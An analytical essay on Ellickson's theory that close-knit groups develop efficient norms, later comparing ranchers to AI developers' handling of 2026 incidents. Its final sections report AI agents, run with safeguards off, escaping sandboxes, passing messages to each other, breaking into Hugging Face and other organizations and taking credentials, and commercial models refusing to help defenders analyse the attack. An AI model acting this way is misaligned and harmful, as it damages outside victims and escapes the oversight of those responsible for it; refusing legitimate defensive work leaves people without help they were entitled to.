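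Karsten concluded that Ellickson's model predicts behavior well in mature British settlements where neighbors shared a culture. It predicts behavior less well on the frontier and is of little use for disputes between settlers and native peoples. In New Zealand, the official responsible for protecting the Maori reported in the early 1840s that settlers' cattle were ruining unfenced Maori crops, while settlers killed Maori hogs at will. The colony's Legislative Council had to change its trespass law in the Maori's favor.

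Much of this fits the hypothesis, because settlers and Maori were not a close-knit group, and people on a new frontier had little history with one another. Salem Village fits less well, because its residents knew each other closely. But one violent quarrel there does not show that the village had a wasteful norm, since people everywhere break good norms. Karsten's sources also make it hard to say how common either outcome was, because quarrels end up in court records, while a neighbor who quietly returns a cow usually leaves no record.

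His material includes one clear response to a change in the cost of keeping animals apart. Large sheep farms in southeastern Australia had relied on distant outstations, each with two shepherds and a hutkeeper. During the gold rush, owners realized that wire fences would let them do without these workers, so they fenced their land. The change was efficient, but each owner could make it to cut his own wage bill, so it is little evidence about norms.

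Other researchers have used farm statistics to study changes in the law. Vogel (1987), in *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, examined the period from 1850 to 1877, when California was replacing its fencing-out rule county by county. According to Ellickson, Vogel used regression analysis to estimate how these changes affected agricultural production. The working paper *Fence Laws vs. Herd Laws* uses an 1875 farm census to study why about half of Kansas counties chose to make farmers fence their crops while the rest made livestock owners restrain their animals.

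Researchers can use such data to test whether the law affected farming, but the California Courts of Appeal (1919) noted that the new rule followed the spread of farming. A county that changed its law might therefore have grown more crops anyway.

Farm statistics are also a poor measure of norms. At Round Mountain, a count of cattle might have reflected the forest leases that traditionalists gave up after the closure, but not the telephone calls or the free hay.

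## Why a close-knit group might keep wasteful or unfair norms

Records of what neighbors and whalers did have not settled whether their norms were the best available. Another approach is to ask what would push a close-knit group toward good norms in the first place. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, argued that since nobody can reliably measure a norm's efficiency, anyone who calls norms efficient should explain why the process that produces them would favor efficient ones. For Ellickson's hypothesis, the explanation seems to need four premises:

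- Members can tell which norms would serve the group.
- They reward people who enforce those norms.
- Better norms replace worse ones.
- Power is spread widely enough that no faction can profit at the expense of the rest.

The law professor Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, described three indirect tests of whether a rule is efficient. The first is whether rational people chose it under conditions that lead them to maximize wealth, the second is whether it would survive competition with other rules in a process that favors efficient ones, and the third is whether it fits a model of efficient behavior. Ellickson's evidence mostly fits the third test. He argued that a sensible group would let small losses go, or let whoever first harpooned a whale claim it.

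Posner argued that under many plausible conditions, the norms of close-knit groups keep members from gaining all they could by acting together. He blamed unequal information, strategic behavior and moral tradition.

### Can members tell what serves the group?

A rancher knows how much a stray cow costs him, but he is less sure how much it would cost his neighbor to keep her in. The best norm depends on both costs. In the hypothetical valley with five ranchers, it also depended on whether at least 18 neighbors had land that cattle could damage, and no resident would have calculated that threshold.

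Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group requires that information about members' conduct circulate easily, but not information about their costs, which people often have reason to exaggerate. For example, a man who hopes his neighbor will pay for a fence can claim that his own cattle never wander and that he has had a bad year.

Members may never compare alternative norms. Posner describes a norm as growing out of many people's more or less unconscious approval or disapproval of what they see. He grants that this has an advantage over legislation, because everyone a norm affects takes a direct part in making it. If a norm hurts Soto too much, he will grumble, and nobody has to calculate his losses. This should work well between two ranchers who have each suffered and caused trespasses, since each knows what both sides feel like. It should work less well when many people each bear a little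 of the harm or when nobody notices it.

People also copy each other, and *Norms in Law and Economics* describes a model in which even sensible copying can lead a group to a bad choice. Suppose ranchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new kind of fence, and each has a private opinion that is right two times in three. The first acts on his opinion. The second sees what the first did. If he disagrees, he has no reason to trust his own opinion more, so he copies. The third knows the second would have copied anyway, so he has learned only the first rancher's opinion, and he copies too.

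The whole valley ends up following one man, who has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If 21 ranchers had each voted according to their own opinions, the majority would have been wrong only about 6 percent of the time.

This kind of mistake arises only when people see what others do without hearing why. Ranchers who discuss fences at the general store should be less prone to it, which supports Ellickson's view. But Shasta County's cattlemen talked to each other constantly and still misunderstood who pays when a car hits a cow, so talking evidently doesn't correct every shared mistake.

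### Who has a reason to enforce a good norm?

Ellickson relied on a few people who would enforce norms at every level, which leaves open why they would take the trouble.

Bendor and Swistak partly answer this question in *The Evolution of Norms*. They assume that people have limited powers of calculation ("bounded rationality") and derive norms that lead people to punish wrongs done to others. In a large class of evolutionary games, behavior is stable only if such norms support it. This helps explain why a lasting group would have third-party punishment, but that punishment need not support a useful norm.

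McAdams, in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997), starts from people's desire for the esteem of others. Under certain conditions, withholding esteem takes no effort, so no one has to take on the burden of punishing. If Reed leaves his cattle in Soto's hay for a month, the neighbors will think less of him without trying. *Norms in Law and Economics* says this requires people who want esteem, a strong pattern of approval or disapproval, a risk that others will find out, and something close to common knowledge of that pattern and that risk.

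Most people will give up little for esteem alone, but McAdams argues that even a weak desire for it can produce a powerful norm because people care how they compare with others. Some try to avoid looking deviant, and others compete to be heroic. Suppose most ranchers collect a stray within three days. If a few start coming the next morning, a man who takes three days looks slow, so he hurries too. Eventually someone drives out at midnight to save a neighbor 33 cents' worth of grass. Everyone enforces the stricter norm for free, even though the lost sleep is now worth more than the grass saved.

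Esteem can also enforce what McAdams calls "nosy" norms, which regulate behavior that barely affects anyone else. Suppose fifteen of twenty families dislike seeing old trucks in a neighbor's yard, and each would pay $5 a year not to see them. The other five families keep trucks for parts and would each lose $40 a year without them. A norm against the trucks would be worth $75 a year to the fifteen and cost the five $200. The fifteen can still enforce it, because they give up nothing by disapproving.

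It is hard to pay neighbors to stop disapproving, especially where people think that offering money is unneighborly. This weakens a possible defense of the hypothesis, that the five families have more at stake and should be able to buy the others off, as they would in Coase's example. This is one of the better objections to the hypothesis because it applies to a group whose members have equal power and harm no outsiders.

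Explaining behavior by motives that nobody can measure is risky because, as Charny points out, a theorist can assume that shame or a guilty conscience is as strong as the explanation requires. McAdams quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and accepts the danger, though he didn't think the field had yet made this mistake. *A Reputation Theory of Social Norms* doesn't rely on esteem, conscience or habit. It argues that people follow norms because rationality alone gives them no clear guidance in strategic situations. But a wasteful norm can provide that guidance as well as a good one.

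Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, find a gap in the game-theoretic account of norms. Suppose Reed mends the fence because he expects his neighbor Soto to respond if he doesn't. If Reed skips the work anyway, Soto learns that Reed isn't playing the strategy Soto attributed to him. Yet the theory requires Soto to keep believing that he is. They conclude that people need law to sustain cooperation as well as to reach it. Evidence from Shasta County can't test this conclusion because the county had courts and a sheriff throughout.

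### When people follow a custom to look reliable

Strategic behavior can keep a wasteful custom going even if everyone understands it. In later work, Posner explained many social practices as signals, in which people give something up to show that they care about the future and are therefore good long-term partners.

In a hypothetical valley of twenty households, nineteen plan to stay and one will soon leave. Custom requires each household to hold a $50 barbecue every year, which nobody enjoys. Neighbors' trust is worth $100 a year to a household that is staying but only $30 to one that is leaving, so only the nineteen hold barbecues. This shows neighbors which household they can't trust and prevents $300 worth of damage, but the barbecues cost $950 in total.

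The valley would be $650 better off without the custom. But a family that dropped it alone would save $50 and lose trust worth $100, because the neighbors would assume it was leaving. Twenty families who know each other could agree to stop together more easily than a city could, but they would first have to admit that they didn't like the barbecues.

*Norms in Law and Economics* cautions that signaling models can explain almost any behavior, given the right assumptions. If the example had assumed that the departing family would do $2,000 of damage, the same barbecues would have been well worth their cost. To find out whether a real custom is wasteful, a researcher would have to estimate the harm it prevents.

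### Do better norms replace worse ones?

In his review for Reason, the economist David Friedman asked how the rules for stray cattle came to look well designed when nobody had designed them. He considered whether societies with better norms might conquer or absorb the others. He rejected this explanation because that process should take centuries, whereas whaling norms seemed to have adjusted quickly when crews hunted a different species.

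Friedman conjectured that the competition takes place among small groups within a society. A few people adopt a good norm among themselves and prosper. Others join or imitate them, and groups with similar norms merge. When conditions change, the process starts again on a smaller scale.

His conjecture implies that a norm can spread this way only if it benefits the first few people who adopt it. Reed and Soto can agree to let small trespasses go and save themselves trouble immediately, whatever anyone else does. Saving water in a shared creek is different. Suppose that ten ranchers use the creek, and each can give up $30 worth of hay to leave more water in it. Each rancher who does so improves the creek by $5 for all ten of them:

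| Ranchers who save water | Each one's gain from the creek | Each one's cost | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | $30 | $20 loss |
| 6 | $30 | $30 | Break even |
| 10 | $50 | $30 | $20 gain |

Two ranchers who start alone lose money, so nobody wants to imitate them. Friedman used the same reasoning to explain why whalers agreed on who owned a whale but not on how many whales to leave alive. Charny similarly distinguishes harming a particular neighbor from gradually using up a shared resource. On this view, Ellickson's best evidence comes from problems that two people could solve on their own, and it gives little reason to expect good norms for problems that require more people.

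Competition among norms may also favor an inefficient one. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2001) used evolutionary game theory in *Competing Norms and Social Evolution* to argue that "survival of the fittest does not imply survival of the efficient". They found that in many games that describe basic problems of property, accidents and contracts, evolution leads away from efficiency, and that law can correct this.

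A small example makes this easier to see, though the numbers are not theirs. Each rancher can share the work of watching cattle with his neighbor and spend little on fences, or keep up his own fences and trust nobody. The table gives what each man earns in a year:

| | Soto shares the watch | Soto relies on his fences |
|---|---|---|
| Reed shares the watch | Each earns $400 | Reed earns $0, Soto earns $300 |
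| Reed relies on his fences | Reed earns $300, Soto earns $0 | Each earns $300 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats it as a prototype of the social contract. Both men do best if they share the watch, but the fences are safer. Now suppose that each rancher deals with many neighbors, has to choose one habit for all of them, and copies whoever seems to be doing better:

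| Neighbors who share the watch | Average earnings from sharing | Earnings from relying on fences | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $360 | $300 | Sharing |
| 75% | $300 | $300 | Neither |
| 60% | $240 | $300 | Fences |
| 10% | $40 | $300 | Fences |

Even if 60 percent of ranchers begin by sharing the watch, they give it up, and everyone ends up $100 a year poorer than they could have been. Chance disturbances make this worse. A lapse by just over a quarter of the ranchers is enough to end sharing when everyone takes part, but once everyone relies on fences, more than three quarters would have to change at about the same time to restore it.

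*Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about games in which the main difficulty is agreeing on a rule. People in its model usually choose what works best given what others do, though they are sometimes slow to change and sometimes make mistakes. In the long run they arrive at efficient and fair rules.

The two conclusions are compatible because the games differ in what people get when their choices don't match. *Norms in Law and Economics* gives the example of two drivers who each get 7 if both keep right, 6 if both keep left, and nothing if they choose different sides. Keeping right gives a driver more on average once about 46 percent of drivers do it, so drivers who start evenly divided will move to the better rule. Fences are a safe choice for a rancher whatever the other ranchers do, but drivers have no such option.

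Letting a neighbor's stray graze takes less trust than sharing a watch over the whole herd. If Reed forgives $10 worth of grass and Soto later bills him for $10, Reed has lost very little by trying. Close-knit groups may therefore find good norms for small matters but stay stuck with bad ones for anything that requires a lot of trust.

How people learn may also matter. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* studies games with several cooperative actions, only some of which work. People who learn from each other reach an efficient outcome from many more starting points than people who rely on their own beliefs about what others will do. Neighbors who exchange news may therefore be more likely to reach an efficient norm, though the fence example shows that copying isn't always enough to get them there.

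### Norms that outlast their use

A norm changes only when many people change how they react, and there is no set date for them all to do so. A few legislators can change a statute at one meeting, much as the supervisors changed the liability rule for 56 square miles around Round Mountain at a single hearing. Posner thinks centralized rules are easier to change for this reason, though less responsive to the people who live under them.

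According to *Norms in Law and Economics*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell trace the delay to childhood, when parents teach simple rules and reinforce them with guilt. For example, a child learns never to break a promise, although a more exact rule would allow breaking one when keeping it does more harm than good. When conditions change, adults may still feel that breaking the old rule is wrong, even if they can see that the rule no longer helps.

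Habits can also survive because people have stopped experimenting. The same survey gives the example of a hypothetical tribe that tries several treatments for malaria, perhaps including quinine bark with inconsistent results, and settles on bleeding. The conclusion seems reasonable, so the tribe never tries the bark again.

Ellickson's later work deals with part of this problem. According to *Norms in Law and Economics*, in 2001 he compared how well norms can be changed by governments and by private "norm entrepreneurs", people who set out to change what others approve of. Norm entrepreneurs add something Friedman found missing from the hypothesis, because a person who notices a wasteful custom can campaign against it without waiting for groups to compete.

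People with something to gain campaign for norms, as the cattlemen did when they rebuked Bob Bosworth's father for paying a trespass victim in cash. Norm entrepreneurs, the people who campaign for norms, speed up change, but whether the change is an improvement depends on who they are and who has to listen to them.

Law is not always better than a slow or wasteful norm. Posner summarizes the work of economists who expect statutes to favor well-organized interests, since a small group with much to gain will spend more on lobbying than a public whose members each lose a little. He replies that the flaws of statutes don't show that norms are good. Posner thought that legislatures and courts do better than close-knit groups under many plausible conditions. *Norms in Law and Economics* describes the choice as between "the purposeless inefficiency of norms" and "the purposeful inefficiency of law".

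### When some members have more power

So far this section has assumed that the group's members are roughly equal. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, propose a theory in which unequal practices last a long time despite being inefficient and having no formal institution to support them. People in their model sometimes deliberately reject a practice because it treats them badly. Even so, a subordinate class's large size can help keep it subordinate.

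In an invented example, four ranchers and forty ranchette owners follow a custom about sharing fence costs. The custom collapses in any year when more than half of either group refuses to follow it. Each person who dislikes it has a one-in-five chance of refusing, whatever the others do.

If the custom favors ranchette owners, it lasts until three of the four ranchers refuse in the same year, which happens about once in 37 years. If it favors ranchers, it lasts until at least 21 of the 40 ranchette owners refuse in the same year, which happens about once in 200,000 years. A custom that favors the smaller group therefore lasts far longer, even if it costs the valley more.

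The second figure is much too pessimistic because real ranchette owners could organize. They could circulate a petition, as Doug Heinz did, or find an ally with more influence. But organizing takes effort, and each of them would rather leave it to someone else.

Charny found a related problem in trade associations, where a cohesive group with a common interest often writes the norms and can favor itself at the expense of more scattered members. He thought the American grain trade was hard to judge. Buyers there could not choose between sellers who followed the association's rules and sellers who didn't, so the rules faced no competition that might have exposed bad ones.

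Ellickson's hypothesis applies only to groups in which informal power is spread broadly. That restriction is legitimate, but a defender of the hypothesis can abuse it. If he sees an unfair norm and concludes that the group must not have been close-knit, no evidence could count against the hypothesis. He would need to judge the distribution of power before looking at the norms, for instance by asking what each member could withhold from the others.

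Law could help the weaker members, but in another article from 1996, Posner warned that rules meant to protect individuals can make membership less valuable and so weaken the group's ability to enforce any of its norms. A newcomer who could sue over every stray animal might need his neighbors' goodwill less, so they would have less influence over him when his dogs chased their calves.

### When outsiders bear the cost

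Even a group whose members are perfectly equal can adopt a norm that harms outsiders. Suppose that ten ranchers each save $200 a year by leaving a road unfenced, and passing drivers lose $6,000 a year in collisions. The norm maximizes the ranchers' welfare because they gain $2,000 a year in total, but it leaves ranchers and drivers together $4,000 a year worse off.

This example is consistent with the hypothesis, under which the ranchers have no reason to count the drivers' losses. *Norms in Law and Economics* groups Ellickson with the legal scholar Robert Cooter as optimists about norms that affect only a group's own members. Both were pessimistic about norms between groups, for the same reason.

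Racial discrimination is a more serious case. In 1995 McAdams argued that norms of discrimination can be both stable and inefficient, and that market competition might not eliminate them. An employer who ignored such a norm might hire better workers and make more money, but could lose the esteem of his own group. If so, the close ties that help neighbors cooperate on fences would also help them exclude other people.

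### Is the hypothesis true but narrow?

Posner restates the hypothesis as a claim about close-knit groups of "well-informed and similarly endowed people" whose cooperation harms nobody else. With that many conditions, the claim is nearly obvious, because equal, well-informed people who deal with one another constantly and can't shift harm onto others have good reason to treat each other sensibly.

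Even so, the conditions don't make the hypothesis true by definition. Twenty equal ranchers can remain stuck with their separate fences, and fifteen well-informed families can shame the other five over their trucks. In both cases the hypothesis predicts that the group will tend toward something better, and the critics give reasons to think it may not. Ellickson claimed only a tendency, so a few wasteful norms would not refute him, but he would need to explain why groups abandon such norms more often than they keep them.

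The conditions also exclude much of what people in Shasta County fought about, because ranchers and ranchette owners had unequal power, motorists were outsiders, and the dispute over open range concerned the ground rules. They leave mostly dealings between ranchers, where the evidence for good norms is strongest and the stakes were usually lowest.

Cooter reviewed Ellickson's book in *Against Legal Centrism* (1993). According to McAdams, he proposed that courts enforce an industry's norms only where the structure of the situation makes them likely to be efficient. A judge would then have to ask who made a norm, who bears its burdens and whether they are the same people, which is easier than measuring the norm's total burden.

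By that standard, the ranchers' habit of feeding each other's strays deserves some trust, because every rancher could expect both to feed a neighbor's cattle and to have their own fed. Their custom against paying cash for trespass deserves less, because cattlemen enforced it and a farmer with no cattle could only lose by it.

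## How AI developers have handled straying agents and promises of restraint

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these models now work as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps toward a goal. In 2026, several developers' agents entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The same companies had made promises about slowing down and letting outsiders check their work. Comparing them with Shasta County's ranchers requires knowing how they responded to the intrusions and what happened to their promises.

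### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. For these tests, it switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that were supposed to have no access to the open internet. Agents that were stuck on very hard tasks found a way out and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. Between July 11 and 13, they got into its internal systems, copied some private data and took passwords and other credentials.

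Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company announced that it had stopped the intrusion, which was run by an AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

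On July 19 an alarm at OpenAI led its staff to look at what the agents had been doing. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

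OpenAI therefore told the victim on the day it found the connection, nine days after the break-in began. It had missed earlier chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other. On July 5, while responding to an outage the agents had caused, its security staff closed one of the holes, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of that response did not know about the messages. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version it was running by August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

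On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account that differ in how much blame the company accepted. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the technical report as saying that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead. The second wording seems fairer, since OpenAI's staff had seen the problem about six weeks before the break-in.

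### Apology, repair and payment

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration" but did not apologize. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thanked Hugging Face. In August the company wrote that its models' behavior "fell well short of where we want to be" and that the incident "should never have occurred". OpenAI thus admitted fault, which is part of an apology, but it addressed the admission to the public, not to Hugging Face.

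OpenAI did more to repair the harm. It helped Hugging Face investigate and gave the company access to models that OpenAI reserves for trusted security work. It also told the maker of the software its agents had escaped through about the flaws they had used. The agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack, and OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners. When reporters asked Altman on July 29 whether there might be more victims, he answered, "There could be, yeah," according to Fortune (2026).

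The offer of models met a need at Hugging Face, whose staff had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models. Those models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. One of them was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CNBC's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model, which it could run on its own computers, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions.

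Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, didn't sue OpenAI. He asked it for a complete record of what the agents had done, so that any researcher could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power for people to build defenses. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither by the end of July. Asking for computing power is a little like a rancher's preference for being repaid in hay, though the amount is far larger.

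OpenAI partly met the demand for openness in August. It published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another 91 pages on how the agents had behaved. But Fortune noted that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May or the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened.

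The largest sacrifices OpenAI described were in its own operations. It paused some training of models meant for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security work. These steps may protect other companies from a similar incident, but they did not compensate Hugging Face. By the ranchers' norm that an owner answers for his animals, OpenAI's record was mixed. It admitted responsibility quickly once it knew and worked hard to improve its safeguards, but by the end of July it had not publicly offered to pay.

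### Other intrusions

The July disclosure led to what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls "a wave of admissions". OpenAI's agents had got into the Australian government's Medicare portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Meta disclosed an incident on August 5, and Google confirmed one in September.

The gap of about three months in the Australian case is much longer than the nine days in July. Hugging Face had caught the intruder itself and announced it publicly, so OpenAI could compare its own findings with that account. A victim that notices nothing depends on the developer to review its records and then notify the victim. Stray cattle are easier for ranchers to notice and trace, because a strange cow in a pasture is hard to miss and usually has a brand.

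Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic then wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." It later walked the letter back. The quotation comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

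The letter resembles a rancher's explanation that somebody left the gate open. That may be true, and it matters for preventing the next escape, but it doesn't help the neighbor. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers whenever safeguards are off is also a problem in itself. OpenAI, which had also left safeguards off, came closer to admitting this when it described its agents' conduct as misaligned and traced some of it to habits that training had rewarded.

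### The promise to pause

Developers had already cooperated on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings, and several companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither arrangement required a company to give up a product or a training run, so they provide little evidence of whether developers would hold back when it hurt their own interests.

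Anthropic had made a more demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No other developer was party to the promise, so Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

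Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* makes a serious case for the change. It argues that removing any one company would probably slow AI progress by less than 10 percent, because its staff, money and computers would mostly go to its competitors. The company that stopped would also lose its influence over the others. The essay favors having each company publicly promise to slow down if all its competitors do. Protesters had marched on several companies' offices to demand that statement. According to the essay, executives had often said something similar informally but never followed up.

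That argument is about whether pausing alone would do any good. It is no reason to rely on the next promise, which would also be easy to withdraw if a competitor caught up.

### Amodei's proposal and the first evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own by letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

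This would be a large change from the usual arrangement. In June, METR (2026) evaluated one of the models that later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Anthropic began within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to lead the work, and said both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledged there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The choice did little to show independence, because an evaluator with that much invested alongside the company it examines has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

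METR was a stronger choice because it is a donation-funded nonprofit that takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started to receive employee-like access by October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and desks. Hugging Face, which another developer's agents had broken into, might also end up inspecting Anthropic, as the two companies were in early talks.

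### Who decides what evaluators publish

Anthropic's Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

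Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even by the companies' own account, the promise had changed within a month, because Anthropic's right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control.

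The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since evaluators with an employee's access will see things that competitors would pay a great deal to know. But readers may need the same facts to judge the danger. For example, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and concluded, in a report published on November 5, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had removed from the published report some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

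Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and so make the danger worse. Readers cannot test that claim without seeing what he removed. Still, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for the company, and Anthropic did not stop it.

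### OpenAI's narrower version

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn a good deal by talking to staff, so that fear would matter whatever the reason for the dismissals.

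On November 16, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that examines the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
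| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor for it | Two assessments, with METR setting its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

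Some of the terms protect the evaluators. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The rule on conversations is stricter, and Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

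Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. The terms support him, since OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment, whereas an employee can look around and follow up whatever seems odd. He also notes that OpenAI tied the pilot to a later and weaker pledge without mentioning Altman's. He is less sure that OpenAI has abandoned Altman's promise, since it described the pilot as a first phase.

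### The accord and the pace of development

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the later pledge, the White House accord of September 29. The accord is voluntary and encourages little more than working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing." By the end of November, both companies had evaluators at work or under contract, so they were keeping the accord on this point.

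Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator finds something that would be expensive to fix. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. Anthropic may provide an early case. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the November report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood.

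The slowdown has not happened. Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down and had not promised that Anthropic would do it alone, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic broke its word. Most of the year covered by METR's figure also came before his essay. But Calvin's list has Anthropic saying, after the accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", and a company that believes this will find it hard to slow down before its competitors do. OpenAI's pauses over the summer were real, though it chose them itself after an embarrassing accident.

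### No punishment from competitors

No frontier developer is known to have punished another for unsafe conduct during these months, for instance by cutting off access to its models or refusing to share information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the demands came from Hugging Face itself. The day after Delangue published them, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, announced a security alliance. Hugging Face joined and OpenAI was not a member, but there is no sign that anyone kept OpenAI out as a penalty.

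Anthropic was badly placed to punish OpenAI, since by July 30 it was explaining intrusions of its own. Instead, Amodei put pressure on OpenAI by making a public promise in his essay, and Altman would have looked careless if he had not matched it. This mild social pressure between competitors got OpenAI to make the pledge, but was less effective at getting it to carry the pledge out in full. Commentators and former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who complained about the shortfall in November.

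Employees and investors also had some influence. In July, more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but they addressed it to the U.S. government. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Fortune expected the company's handling of the Hugging Face affair to affect the share price.

### The law in the background

All of this was subject to law. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it. State attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions when it restructured its business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the nonprofit that controls those decisions must answer for the July incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine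 developers of general-purpose models.

In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the count is roughly right, the intrusions that developers have described publicly are a small part of what happened.

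Developers are also trying to shape the laws that will govern them. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it later shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

It is hard to say how much of the developers' restraint was voluntary. In ITPro's view, political pressure had forced OpenAI to admit evaluators, while Mowshowitz wrote that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything." The California suit can't have started the process, because OpenAI was already finalizing the evaluators' contracts in October. But by then OpenAI had been through a break-in that the victim reported to the police, and had signed an accord at the White House. Altman made his pledge after the break-in and possibly after the accord.

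## Whether the Shasta case carries over to AI developers

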